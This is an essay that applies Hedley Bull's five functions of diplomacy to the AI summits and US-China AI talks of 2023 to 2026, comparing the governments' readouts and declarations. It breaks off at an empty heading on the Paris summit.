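# Hedley Bull's Five Functions of Diplomacy and the AI Diplomacy of 2023 to 2026

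## Hedley Bull's account of diplomacy

Hedley Bull (1932–85) was an Australian scholar of international relations who asked how states keep order among themselves when no government stands above them. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), he argued that they do so through a handful of settled practices, including diplomacy. He gave diplomacy five functions: letting governments communicate, negotiating agreements, gathering information about other countries, reducing friction, and symbolising a society of states.

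Since November 2023, governments have held a series of international summits on AI, beginning at Bletchley Park in England. The United States and China, whose companies lead the field, opened their own talks in Geneva in May 2024 and returned to the subject in 2026. Their leaders have also made statements about keeping humans in control of nuclear and military decisions. No authority can give orders to both Washington and Beijing, and some people who fear dangerous AI hold that only such an authority could contain it. Bull died long before this debate about AI, but he had worked on the older, related question of how nuclear-armed states could live beside one another without a world government.

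Bull directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Unit at the British Foreign Office before he took chairs at the Australian National University and then at Oxford (Kerr 2018, *Bull, Hedley (1932–85)*). Despite this experience, diplomacy was never his main interest. Hall (2006), in *Diplomacy, Anti-diplomacy and International Society*, points out that Bull gave it real attention only in *The Anarchical Society*, perhaps because he thought its main features self-evident. Nearly everything he said about diplomacy is in the seventh chapter of that book, which relies on terms he defined in the first three.

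### Order, system, society, institution

Bull defined order in social life as a pattern of activity that sustains certain elementary goals: people have some security against violence, can expect others to keep their promises, and can count on keeping what they possess. This is a stronger sense of order than the one that distinguishes a row of books on a shelf from a heap on the floor. It requires the arrangement to serve a purpose, as when a librarian arranges the books by author or subject.

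International order is the same idea applied to states. It is a pattern of activity that sustains the elementary goals of the society of states, including the survival of that society, the independence of its members, and peace in the limited sense that war between members is the exception. States also pursue the goals of ordinary social life when they spare each other's envoys, keep treaties and respect each other's territory. Bull ranked peace below independence and the survival of the society. States have gone to war to stop one power from swallowing the rest, and he thought such wars could serve order, so he listed war among the things that maintain it.

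Humphreys (2017), in *Bull's Political Vision*, points to a further distinction between "order among states" and order "among mankind as a whole". Bull called the order of mankind as a whole *world order*, and he valued international order largely for what it contributes to world order. International order can exist without world order. For example, two governments could settle all their disputes over AI and still leave their own citizens exposed to a dangerous system.

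An international system exists when states have enough contact, and enough effect on one another's decisions, that each must take the others into account when it acts. The states don't need goodwill or common rules. Many American scholars of Bull's day pictured states as self-contained units that collide like billiard balls. Kerr contrasts this with Bull's view that states have enough gentler dealings to behave, at least to some degree, as parts of a whole.

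An international society requires more than an international system. Bull wrote that states form a society when they are aware of some common interests and values, "conceive themselves to be bound by a common set of rules" in their dealings, and "share in the working of common institutions". He illustrated the difference with Ottoman Turkey, China and Japan. European states traded with these countries, fought them, exchanged envoys and signed agreements with them well before the two sides regarded each other as members of one society under one set of rules. Bull concluded that envoys and agreements do not by themselves prove that a society exists, and the same reasoning applies to meetings of ministers at AI summits.

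Humphreys stresses that Bull treated international society as only one element of the states system, alongside "war and struggle for power" and the conflicts and loyalties that run across borders. Its strength could change from decade to decade, and in 1977 Bull thought its foothold precarious. Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, held that people without a common power live in a state of war. The core of Bull's reply was that the absence of a world government does not settle whether states form a society.

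Bull used "institution" to mean a settled set of habits and practices serving common goals, not necessarily an organisation with a building and a staff. He named five institutions of international society: the balance of power, international law, diplomacy, war, and the management of the system by the great powers. They keep states working together and, in a phrase that Kerr quotes, "moderate their tendency to lose sight of common interests". The term can mislead in the case of AI, because the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up to test advanced models are organisations. They would belong to an institution in Bull's sense only through the habits that grew up around them, for instance if governments came to expect their testers to compare results.

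### Diplomacy, and the rules it takes for granted

Bull defined diplomacy as the business that states and other "entities with standing in world politics" conduct with one another peacefully through "official agents". Kerr reports that scholars still quote this definition more than almost any other, though they now add qualifications about globalisation and new communications technology.

Bull's definition is wider than some ordinary senses of the word. One covers only the work of professionals, the ambassadors and foreign-ministry officials for whom Bull kept the old-fashioned word "diplomatists". Another refers to a tactful manner, as when someone praises a reply as diplomatic. In the wide sense, a science minister's speech at a summit is diplomacy, and so is a telephone call between two presidents, even if one of them is rude and therefore conducts it badly.

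Even the wide sense of diplomacy covers only part of what happened at the AI summits. Companies attended and made promises there. Their executives are not official agents of a state, so a laboratory's promise to test its models is not in itself an act of diplomacy, though a government's effort to extract that promise at an international meeting may be. Meetings of scientists from rival countries are also excluded, unless governments send the scientists or use what they bring back. Bull knew that such actors mattered. Humphreys recalls that Bull placed business enterprises, trade unions, churches and professional associations in a "wider world political system" of which the system of states is only a part. But Bull doubted that they mattered more, relative to states, in the 1970s than in earlier periods, and Humphreys thinks that judgement no longer holds. If Humphreys is right, a record limited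 to what governments did will understate what happened at the summits.

Bull held that diplomacy depends on the states concerned accepting "complex rules and conventions". An envoy can deliver an unwelcome message only if the host will not kill or imprison him for it. Officials have to know who speaks for a state, who sits where, and what a signature commits them to. Governments wrote much of this down in the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, which protects diplomats from arrest and forbids the host's police to enter an embassy without consent, but the practices are centuries older.

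When American and Chinese officials flew to Geneva to discuss AI, they already shared conventions of diplomatic immunity and protocol, but they had no common rules about AI. Their meeting therefore shows the old conventions at work and is poor evidence that new ones are developing.

It also means that diplomacy depends on the society it is supposed to help sustain. The Norwegian scholar Iver Neumann has objected that Bull reduced diplomacy to a reflection of international society. Abigail Temperley, in E-International Relations' *Is Hedley Bull's Institution of Diplomacy Constitutive or Reflective of International Society?*, replies that the two shape each other, since earlier diplomats negotiated the rules that diplomats now take for granted. Her main example is the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, in which negotiators ending a religious war laid down principles of sovereignty and non-interference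 that states still invoke.

### The five functions

The word "function" is ambiguous in social theory, and Bull used it carefully. He meant that diplomacy is one of the causes of whatever order exists in international society, not that international society has needs which diplomacy exists to meet. Each function is therefore a causal claim that evidence can count against.

Communication comes first because the other functions depend on it. Through diplomacy the political leaders of states send each other messages, and Bull thought that without this there could be no international system, let alone a society. "There is more to communication than the exchange of messages", he wrote in a passage that E-International Relations quotes, because someone must also understand and interpret them. A diplomatist's job is to find words that a foreign government will take in the intended sense, and to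 explain at home what that government meant by its own. This is difficult in AI diplomacy because words such as "safety", "control" and "autonomous" have no single settled meaning even within one language.

The second function is the negotiation of agreements. Without it, Bull wrote, relations between political communities would consist only of "fleeting, hostile encounters". Agreement is possible when the parties' interests overlap at some point and the parties recognize the overlap. Their interests can overlap without being the same, as when a buyer and a seller want different things from a sale. The negotiator's job is to find the overlap and make both sides aware of it. Bull considered this hopeless when a government conceives of its foreign policy as the enforcement of "a claim to universal authority", or as a campaign for the true faith against heretics, or when it pursues its own interests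 without regard for anyone else's. He thought negotiation went best in private, between professionals who respected one another. Kerr grants that this may look dated now that campaign groups and other outsiders take part, but she finds that private exchange still has many advocates and can still produce good results. The AI summits produced non-binding statements, which governments endorse without taking on a duty in international law. These are not treaties, but they count as agreements for Bull's purposes so long as the parties found common ground.

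The third function is gathering the information about other countries that governments need to make foreign policy. Every state tries to hide certain things about itself and is keen for others to know certain other things. Bull admitted that journalists, analysts and spies supply much of the information, but he thought the diplomatist's special contribution came from "day-to-day personal dealings with the leading political strata" of the host country, which reveal what its leaders believe and what they may do next. E-International Relations cites an example from G. R. Berridge's textbook on diplomacy. During the American mediation between Egypt and Israel in 1977–79, President Carter's administration badly needed to gauge the mood of the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, which satellites could not show, and relied heavily on reports from its ambassador in Cairo. It is less clear how much such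 personal contact helps with AI, because much of what a government wants to know about a rival's AI is technical, and the rival's ministers may not know it either.

The fourth function addresses friction, which arises when political communities live side by side, each with its own "values, preoccupations, prejudices and sensibilities". Bull thought friction was always present, even between close friends, and often had little to do with what the parties really wanted. A careless phrase or a misread gesture can sour relations between states that have no substantive dispute. Diplomacy prevents some of this friction and limits the damage from the rest, mainly through the tact and patience of diplomats. Bull was struck by how little the recommendations in the literature on the ideal ambassador had changed in several hundred years. This remedy works only for friction. If two states both want to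 lead the world in AI and only one can, their interests conflict, and tact will not resolve that conflict, though it may stop it from becoming worse than it has to be.

The last function is symbolic. By their presence, diplomats are "visible expressions of the existence of rules" to which states give some allegiance. Bull's chief example was the diplomatic corps, the foreign diplomats living in a capital city, and he called the profession the "custodian of the idea of international society". An embassy with no messages to pass and no treaty to negotiate still performs this function. An AI summit is a different sort of symbol because it lasts only a few days, and it is an open question whether it can do what Bull thought the corps did by being permanent.

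Governments had already listed an embassy's tasks in the Vienna Convention: representing its state, protecting that state's interests and citizens, negotiating with the host government, finding out about conditions in the host country by lawful means, and promoting friendly relations. Much of Bull's list is recognisable here, but the convention describes what an embassy does for the country that sends it, whereas Bull asked what diplomacy contributes to order among states. An ambassador who skilfully deceived the host government might serve his own country well and contribute nothing to order.

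The functions also overlap in practice, so one meeting may serve several of them, succeeding at one while failing at another. For example, negotiators who fail to reach an agreement have sometimes learned a good deal about each other. A single verdict on "AI diplomacy" would hide such differences, so it makes more sense to judge each function separately.

In the second half of the chapter, Bull took the functions in turn and asked whether each still mattered in an age when leaders could fly to meet one another and foreign ministries had lost their monopoly. Humphreys observes that these verdicts were provisional. Bull wrote repeatedly about the role an institution played at "present", by which he meant the 1970s. Humphreys concludes that it is quite proper to revise such verdicts. Testing the functions against a record Bull could not have known therefore follows roughly the method he used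 himself.

### Attempted, performed, consequential

A function can fall short at different stages, so each one raises three questions: whether governments attempted it, whether they performed it, and whether it was consequential, meaning that it changed what some state did.

The direct line between Washington and Moscow shows how much the answers can differ. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had taken hours to get through. In June 1963 the two governments attempted to improve communication by agreeing to set up a direct teleprinter link. It opened at the end of August, and for almost four years the operators sent little over it except test messages. Then, in June 1967, war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours, and the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson used the line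 in earnest. At one point Johnson sent word that American aircraft, which Soviet forces could see taking off, were going to the scene of an attack on an American ship, the *Liberty*. Communication was performed in this case, since the message was sent, arrived, and had a plain meaning. Whether it was consequential is harder to establish. The message may well have kept someone in Moscow from misreading the flight, but to be sure one would have to know what the Soviet side would have done without it.

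Evidence of an attempt is the easiest to find. An invitation, an agenda that includes the subject, or a delegation's trip is enough.

The evidence that diplomacy performed a function depends on the function. For communication, it is that both sides later describe the same message in compatible terms. For negotiation, an agreed text shows that the parties reached a result, and its wording shows how much they agreed on. For information, the evidence is that a government learned something new through the contact. For reducing friction, there must have been an actual dispute or scare that officials used the contact to calm. The symbolic function is the hardest to establish, but useful evidence includes who came, who stayed away, and whether those present treated one another as parties to common rules.

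Evidence of diplomacy's consequences has to come from outside the meeting, such as a law, a budget, an order to the armed forces, or a change in the daily work of a ministry or testing body. The change must come after the diplomacy, and there should be some visible sign that the diplomacy led to it.

The announcement of a meeting shows that governments intended to talk, which answers only the question about attempts. Because it is written beforehand, it cannot show whether anyone raised the subject or whether the other side understood the point. Even afterwards, the public often has little to go on except readouts, which are each government's own published summaries of the meeting and may differ considerably. If two readouts report the same point, that is decent evidence that the message was understood. If only one does, it shows what that government wanted the public to believe about the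 conversation, and perhaps no more.

Bull believed that negotiation goes best in private, so the exchanges that went well may have left the least on paper. A gap in the public record therefore means only that nobody has shown a function to have been performed, not that it was not performed. The absence of any recorded consequences is stronger evidence, because a government can seldom hide a law or a large budget for long. Military orders are easier to hide, which is an important exception when the subject is nuclear weapons.

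### Two rival explanations

Even when a state changes course after a meeting, the diplomacy may have played no part in the change, and two other explanations need to be considered each time.

One possible explanation is that the governments would have acted the same way without the talks. States often have their own reasons for caution. No general needs a foreign diplomat to persuade him that a machine should not start a nuclear war without human approval. If two governments already hold such a view and then announce it together, the announcement is true, but the talks did not cause the policy. A policy in force before the first meeting cannot be a result of that meeting. If states that took no part in the talks moved in the same direction at about the same time, the changes probably had a common cause. Evidence against this explanation would be a concession that a government had earlier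 refused, or a provision in a national document that makes sense only as the other side's request.

The explanation has limits even where it is correct. A state that announces what it already planned to do may still tell its rival something useful, and may find the policy harder to drop later, having announced it publicly. The talks would then have served the function of communication even though they did not produce the policy.

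The other explanation is that the talks were for domestic show. A leader whose public is nervous about AI gains from appearing to deal with it, and a photograph with a foreign counterpart is an easy way to do so. If this explanation is right, one would expect statements written for the home audience, timing that suits an election or a party congress, and no officials with instructions to carry the matter further. Unpublicised working sessions, a commitment that made the leader less popular at home, or follow-up that continued after press coverage had faded would be evidence against it. None of these signs is decisive, and a politician can want the applause and also mean what he says.

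This explanation is awkward to apply to the symbolic function, because symbols are meant for display. For that function, the important question is whether other states responded to the display as a sign of common rules or ignored it as another country's domestic politics.

### The meetings

Most of the record comes from nine meetings between November 2023 and November 2026. Four were international summits on AI, and the other five were between the United States and China only.

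| Date | Place | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park | United Kingdom (host), United States, China, 25 other countries and the European Union |
| May 2024 | Geneva | Officials of the United States and China |
| May 2024 | Seoul | South Korea and the United Kingdom (co-hosts), with other governments and the European Union |
| November 2024 | Lima | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping |
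| February 2025 | Paris | France and India (co-chairs), with other governments and the European Union |
| February 2026 | Delhi | India (host), with other governments |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Donald Trump and Xi Jinping |
| September 2026 | Washington | Donald Trump and Xi Jinping |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen | Donald Trump and Xi Jinping |

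## Communication between the United States and China on AI

Communication in Bull's sense includes interpretation, which means judging what the sender of a message intended and how seriously to take it. If a foreign ministry says it is "gravely concerned", any competent translator can translate the phrase, but only someone who has followed that ministry for years will know whether it uses the phrase every month or only when it is about to recall an ambassador.

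Bull regarded diplomats as the experts in this work. Political leaders now also write to one another directly, but according to E-International Relations, ordinary diplomacy between two states has changed very little since the fifteenth century.

Officials who meet once will misread some of what they hear, and they can correct their mistakes only by meeting again, so a regular channel is more useful for interpretation than a single grand meeting. Interpretation also requires people who know how the other government talks and understand AI well enough to tell a technical worry from a political one.

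Outsiders can seldom observe this communication directly, so they have to compare the two governments' readouts. Even matching readouts can mislead, because negotiators sometimes agree on wording that each side can interpret differently.

### The Geneva talks

The talks grew out of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2023 at Woodside, near San Francisco. Their officials had by then been preparing for them for months, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). The two delegations met behind closed doors in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

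The Chinese foreign ministry named the participants in a readout that Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated. Yang Tao, who headed the ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the meeting with two Americans, Seth Center and Tarun Chhabra. Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, and Chhabra was the senior director for technology and national security on the White House's National Security Council. Yang's delegation included officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The American delegation included officials from the Commerce Department.

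The delegations were promising by Bull's standard. Foreign-policy officials ran the meeting, joined by colleagues who worked on domestic technology policy. The US Commerce Department took part, and it administered the policy that Beijing most resented, the controls on selling advanced chips to China. Neither country's defence ministry was listed as taking part, which limited what anyone could usefully say about military AI.

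In *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Manoj Harjani described the participants as mid-level officials whose governments expected no tangible outcome. He still thought the meeting was worthwhile, given how tense relations had been, because it set a precedent for later talks that might reduce the risk of miscommunication.

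Each side explained how it saw the risks of AI, what it was doing to govern the technology, and how it hoped to use AI for economic and social development. The Chinese officials wanted the United Nations to take the lead in governing AI worldwide. China-US Focus reports that they also tried to get Washington to reverse its tightening of limits on technology exports, and suggested that the two countries consider joint research and development on AI. The same article predicted that Washington would resist both ideas on national security grounds. The meeting produced no decisions or joint statement.

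### Two accounts of one meeting

The two governments issued no joint statement, and each gave its own account of the talks. *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, Keaten and Chan's report for the Associated Press, includes both the National Security Council's account and Beijing's.

| | Washington's account | Beijing's account |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
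| Main subject | AI safety and risk management | The risks of AI and its global governance |
| Complaint | "The misuse of AI" by China and others | American "restrictions and pressure" on China in AI |
| Reason for talking | To manage competition responsibly | To carry out what the two presidents agreed near San Francisco |

The accounts agree that the two sides had a civil discussion about the risks of AI, which is decent evidence that each government got its general view across. They are weaker evidence that the complaints got across, because each government publicised the complaint it had made but not the one it had received. Both sides may still have understood the complaints perfectly, since governments rarely publicise a rebuke from a rival.

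In AI policy, "misuse" usually refers to harm that people do on purpose with a system that works as intended, as opposed to an accident or a system that escapes control. By using that word and naming China, the Americans indicated that they were worried about what China might do with AI, as well as about dangers to both countries. The Chinese officials then had to work out which uses the Americans meant. They may have meant election interference, which China-US Focus lists among American concerns at the time, along with fake videos of politicians.

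The Chinese protest gave American officials less new information. They already knew that Beijing disliked the export controls, which Washington had greatly expanded in October 2022. They now learned that Beijing would raise the controls even at a meeting about the risks of AI, and might not agree to discuss safety separately from chips. RSIS cited this passage of the readout as a sign that export controls would complicate any further talks.

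The two sides' entries in the row on reasons for talking may reflect a wider disagreement about how to describe the relationship. Chinese officials had long objected to Washington calling the whole relationship a competition, and their readout instead based the talks on a promise between the presidents. An American who didn't know this might have taken the reference to San Francisco as a courtesy.

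The force of the protest in English can also depend heavily on the translator. Keaten and Chan, like Geopolitechs, use the phrase "restrictions and pressure". CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which the Chinese government carried on its English-language website, has "restrictions and repression". The Chinese word, *daya*, suggests beating something down. "Pressure" is milder, while English speakers mostly use "repression" for what a government does to its own people. Descriptions of China's attitude vary too. Geopolitechs describes a "stern stance" and CGTN a "solemn position", while Keaten and Chan write that the Chinese representatives "rebuked" Washington. An official who read only one of these versions could think Beijing was anything from irritated to outraged, whereas Yang's counterparts had the chance to ask him what he meant.

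The Geneva meeting seems to have been an exchange of views, as both governments called it, rather than a show for voters. A government that wanted a show would probably have sent somebody well known and found something for the two sides to sign. The published complaints, however, may have been meant for a domestic audience.

### Twenty-eight months without a second round

Both governments seemed to want another meeting. Nathaniel Fick, the American ambassador at large for cyberspace and digital policy, said in June 2024 that Washington was interested in continuing the talks. China-US Focus suggests that the two sides might discuss, for example, how each was aligning its most advanced AI systems with human values. In August, after Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, held talks in Beijing, China said a second round of AI talks would follow at a suitable time.

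The next formal dialogue on AI in the public record took place on 20 September 2026, twenty-eight months after the first, in Geneva. A week after the Geneva meeting, RSIS had warned that a new Trump administration might suspend the talks. The change of president does not explain the whole gap, however, because Biden's officials did not hold a second meeting in his remaining eight months in office.

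Biden and Xi still addressed one part of the subject of AI in the Lima statement of November 2024, but officials lost the forum in which they could have gone back over the words they had used in Geneva. A new American president brings in his own White House staff, so some of what the American side had learned in Geneva probably left with the outgoing staff.

By Bull's standard, the Geneva talks were a creditable first conversation, but the channel never became regular. The two sides held no second meeting at which they could have learned what they had misunderstood at the first.

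### The 2026 AI dialogue

Donald Trump met Xi three times in 2026, first in Beijing in May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that the two countries' leaders had never met so often in a single year (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). It is unclear how much the Beijing summit contributed to the AI channel. The governments did not announce the new forum until September, and by then economic officials had taken over the subject.

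On Sunday 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. The talks covered trade and AI, according to *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (Reuters, 2026). This was the eighth round of trade consultations, and most of the agenda concerned tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement. *Commerce Ministry: China and the US Held Their First Dialogue on AI* (CCTV News, 2026) named He and Bessent as the leads for the AI session.

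A spokesman for China's commerce ministry called the session the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry needed the qualification because Beijing had already called the Geneva talks the first. The wording also suggests that the ministry did not regard the New York session as the long-delayed second round. The governments had resumed the conversation, but in a different forum and under different ministries.

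The two sides also left chip export controls, the subject of Beijing's protest in 2024, out of the AI talks, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. This probably made it easier to discuss risk without arguing about sanctions, but it also meant that the new talks officially excluded the most important point China had wanted to make in Geneva.

In a television interview the next day, Bessent said that the two sides had agreed to set up a formal dialogue and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. He also wanted them to start work on protocols, so that both governments would have a common understanding of the main dangers. *Bessent Says China and the US Will Hold AI Safety Talks Again in Shenzhen in Two Months* (Hong Kong Economic Journal, 2026) reports two of his examples: AI agents that run out of control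 and groups that answer to no state. Such a common understanding is close to what Bull meant by interpretation. It is much easier to agree on what counts as an out-of-control agent before one appears than during an emergency.

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. The White House published its summary that night, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews.com put the two side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In both, the governments create a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", set the next exchange for November, and agree on a channel for reporting incidents, in the same order and nearly the same words. The summaries are so similar that officials must have settled the wording together, which nobody had managed in Geneva. This shared wording is the best evidence in the record that the two sides had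 understood each other.

The two countries used different names for the forum. The White House called it the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, while Beijing called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had started calling the technology "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two countries had agreed to use his term. If China did agree, its state news agency, Xinhua, still used only "AI" in *Urgent* (2026), its bulletin on the same agreement.

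The difference in names may matter little while officials are only exchanging views, since each side knows what the other means. It could matter more once somebody has to decide whether a particular event falls under the agreement. Most people who work on AI use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than any human being. A serious failure in an ordinary AI program that runs a power grid would clearly be a matter for an AI dialogue, but a literal-minded official could argue that it had nothing to do with super intelligence.

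The two governments also described the agenda differently. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that China's public summary mentioned neither topic. Beijing may have accepted both in private, but until it says so, they can be treated only as topics Washington hoped to discuss.

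It is uncertain whether the November exchange took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for it. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later and talked about AI. After returning, Bessent reported an understanding about human involvement in military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Either government could call the leaders' conversation the promised exchange. But in September Bessent had spoken of a meeting of senior officials, and there is no clear public evidence that one took place.

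A conversation between presidents is a poor substitute for such a meeting. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports Trump as saying that he and Xi were both very interested in superintelligence but did not discuss how to define it. The source is weak, but if it is right, the leaders did not address the question that the two names for the dialogue had raised.

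### Can treasury officials and presidents do a diplomatist's work?

Bull would have recognised the move from Geneva to New York. By 1977 he was already describing a long decline in the position of the professional diplomatist. Presidents and ministers flew to see one another, and domestic ministries dealt directly with their counterparts abroad, so the resident ambassador had become one of many channels between governments. Bull acknowledged this decline but did not think it had made the diplomatist's skills unnecessary. Hall finds the chapter on diplomacy revealing partly because it shows how Bull saw the prospects of international society in the last quarter of the twentieth century.

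The AI talks are an extreme case of the decline in professional diplomacy that Bull described. In 2024, a foreign-ministry official led the Chinese side. In 2026, a Chinese vice-premier and the US treasury secretary, neither of whom held a diplomatic post, discussed AI at a bank's headquarters between items on tariffs.

The newer arrangement has considerable advantages. Bessent and He outrank anyone who went to Geneva and are much closer to their presidents. Yang, Center and Chhabra could not be sure that senior leaders would act on the messages they took home. The trade consultations also have a recurring reason to continue, which the Geneva forum lacked. Tariffs and truces expire, so economic officials have to keep meeting, and they can discuss AI alongside their other business. Officials who meet this often also learn how their counterparts talk, which is part of what an ambassador used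 to gain by living abroad. The published texts from September 2026 also match each other far better than the Geneva readouts did.

The main counterargument is that trade talks make a warning about AI harder to trust. If Bessent tells He that a certain kind of AI system is dangerous an hour after the two have bargained over tariffs, He has good reason to wonder whether this is a warning or a bargaining move. The same warning would be easier to believe from an arms-control specialist, who has nothing to trade. Expertise is also a problem, because neither man's post requires him to know how AI models fail, whereas Yang brought the science ministry and the internet regulator to Geneva. A foreign-ministry lawyer would probably also have resolved the problem of the two names by asking for one more sentence saying that both cover the same technology.

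Older writers on diplomacy distrusted meetings between political leaders for a related reason. Harold Nicolson, a British diplomat who wrote a standard handbook on diplomacy in 1939, warned that frequent visits between foreign ministers raise public expectations, allow too little time for patient discussion, and cause misunderstandings. Presidents have even less time and a larger audience. Bessent has said that the relationship between Trump and Xi now defines relations between their countries, and a channel that depends on two men may not survive either one leaving office. The Geneva forum weakens this last objection, though, because it was run largely by foreign-policy officials and still met only once.

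The economic channel seems better at getting a message to someone who can act on it, but there is little sign that it is better at establishing what the message means. The governments could do both by having specialists work under Bessent and He, and the proposed protocols would need such people anyway. But EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff even the incident channel.

Some of this work has taken place in unofficial meetings. China-US Focus describes American and Chinese experts using them to clarify terminology, go through case studies and simulate conflicts involving AI. It predicted that on military questions these meetings would remain more productive than official ones. They may fall outside Bull's definition of diplomacy, but they are the closest thing in the record to the patient interpretation he had in mind.

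It is harder to show that this communication changed what either state did. Beijing's clearest message in Geneva concerned export controls, and Washington kept them. BigGo Finance reports that Washington tightened the rules on advanced AI chips again just before the Shenzhen summit. Washington may have understood the complaint and rejected it. No one has traced a Chinese law or order to the American complaint about misuse.

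Of the possible results of this communication, the new forum is the most likely, but domestic politics may also explain it. Washington and Beijing announced it after weeks of public calls for stricter regulation of AI and less than six weeks before the American midterm elections, so Trump had reasons at home to want it. However, he said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, which fits poorly with an aim of reassuring voters. On the present record, both governments tried to communicate about AI and partly succeeded, but nobody has yet shown that either acted differently as a result.

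## Agreements reached at the AI summits

Two governments can understand each other and still disagree. In Bull's account, a negotiator has to find a point where their interests overlap to reach an agreement. In November 2023 the United States wanted to keep its lead in AI, China wanted a say in the rules, and poorer countries wanted a share of the benefits. They still had a narrow common interest that a negotiator could work with, because none of them wanted a chatbot to help a terrorist make a virus.

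Bull considered negotiation hopeless under some foreign policies. A government that claims universal authority, for example, would weaken its claim by bargaining. E-International Relations cites the Syrian opposition as a party that saw no common interest, since it refused to talk to Russia in 2012 because Moscow had supported President Assad. Wanting to lead the world in AI does not by itself rule out negotiation. Commercial rivals regularly sign agreements, and fail to only when one stops caring what the other needs.

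In Bull's view, privacy helps because it keeps out "competing preoccupations and loyalties". An official who proposes a concession in public has to defend it at home before he knows what he will get for it. In private, he can withdraw it if the other side offers nothing.

Officials settled most of the wording of the AI summit declarations ahead of the public events. Before the Delhi summit, for example, the Council of the EU circulated a revised draft to European delegations as a restricted document, *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026). Its preamble left the number of participating countries blank, since the drafters did not yet know how many governments would accept the text.

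### Bletchley, November 2023

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration from the first summit. New Zealand joined them almost a year later, according to the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

The governments promised to identify the AI risks that worried all of them and to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks. Each would develop its own policies for those risks, including ways of testing models and enough expertise in government to use them. They also agreed to support an international network of research on the safety of the most advanced, or "frontier", models, and to meet again in 2024. They declared that companies building unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged those companies to explain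 how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

The words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" occur five times in the Bletchley Declaration, which is about three pages long. For example, the governments resolved to identify and understand the risks of frontier AI and "as appropriate act". They also recognised that their approaches might differ because of national circumstances and laws. This wording made it possible for the United States and China to endorse the same document, since neither had to accept the other's rules.

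On the second day a smaller group discussed the testing of new models. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but not China. The two texts from Bletchley therefore show two different overlaps. Many governments could agree on a description of the danger, but only a small group, mostly American allies, discussed what to do with an actual model.

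The governments did meet again, in Seoul six months later. Britain also commissioned a scientific report and opened an AI safety institute, and the government told Parliament that both were part of its work around the Bletchley summit. But Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, had announced the institute a week before the delegates arrived, so it can't be a result of what they agreed. The American president had likewise signed an executive order on AI safety two days before the summit opened.

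### Seoul, May 2024

Governments adopted two texts at the second summit, at different levels of government and with different memberships. Leaders of the European Union and the same ten countries that had joined the safety-testing session at Bletchley adopted the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) on 21 May. They treated safety, innovation and inclusion as interrelated goals, supported the creation of more safety institutes, and added an annex on cooperation in safety science.

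The next day ministers from twenty-seven countries and the European Union endorsed a longer statement. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, gives both counts, which match the names listed in the texts. Brazil, China and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley text but do not appear in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Mexico and New Zealand are new. Ireland's absence matters little because the European Union took part.

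Chinese officials had discussed the risks of AI with Americans in Geneva only eight days earlier, so China's absence did not mean that it refused to talk about the subject. Beijing may have disliked the wording or objected to joining a text whose main points a group of American allies had worked out without it.

The ministers went further than anyone had at Bletchley. They described particular dangers, including AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons and AI that evades human oversight. They also promised to work on thresholds, the levels of capability or risk beyond which a model would be too dangerous without extra safeguards, and to have proposals ready for discussion before the next summit, in France. This was the most specific promise governments made at any of the four summits.

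South Korea also pledged to set up a safety institute, and the Korea Economic Institute records plans for the institutes to meet in San Francisco later that year. South Korea set up its institute in November 2024, and the San Francisco meeting took place the same month. But when governments met in Paris, they adopted no common thresholds, and their statement contains no proposal for any.

### Paris, February 2025

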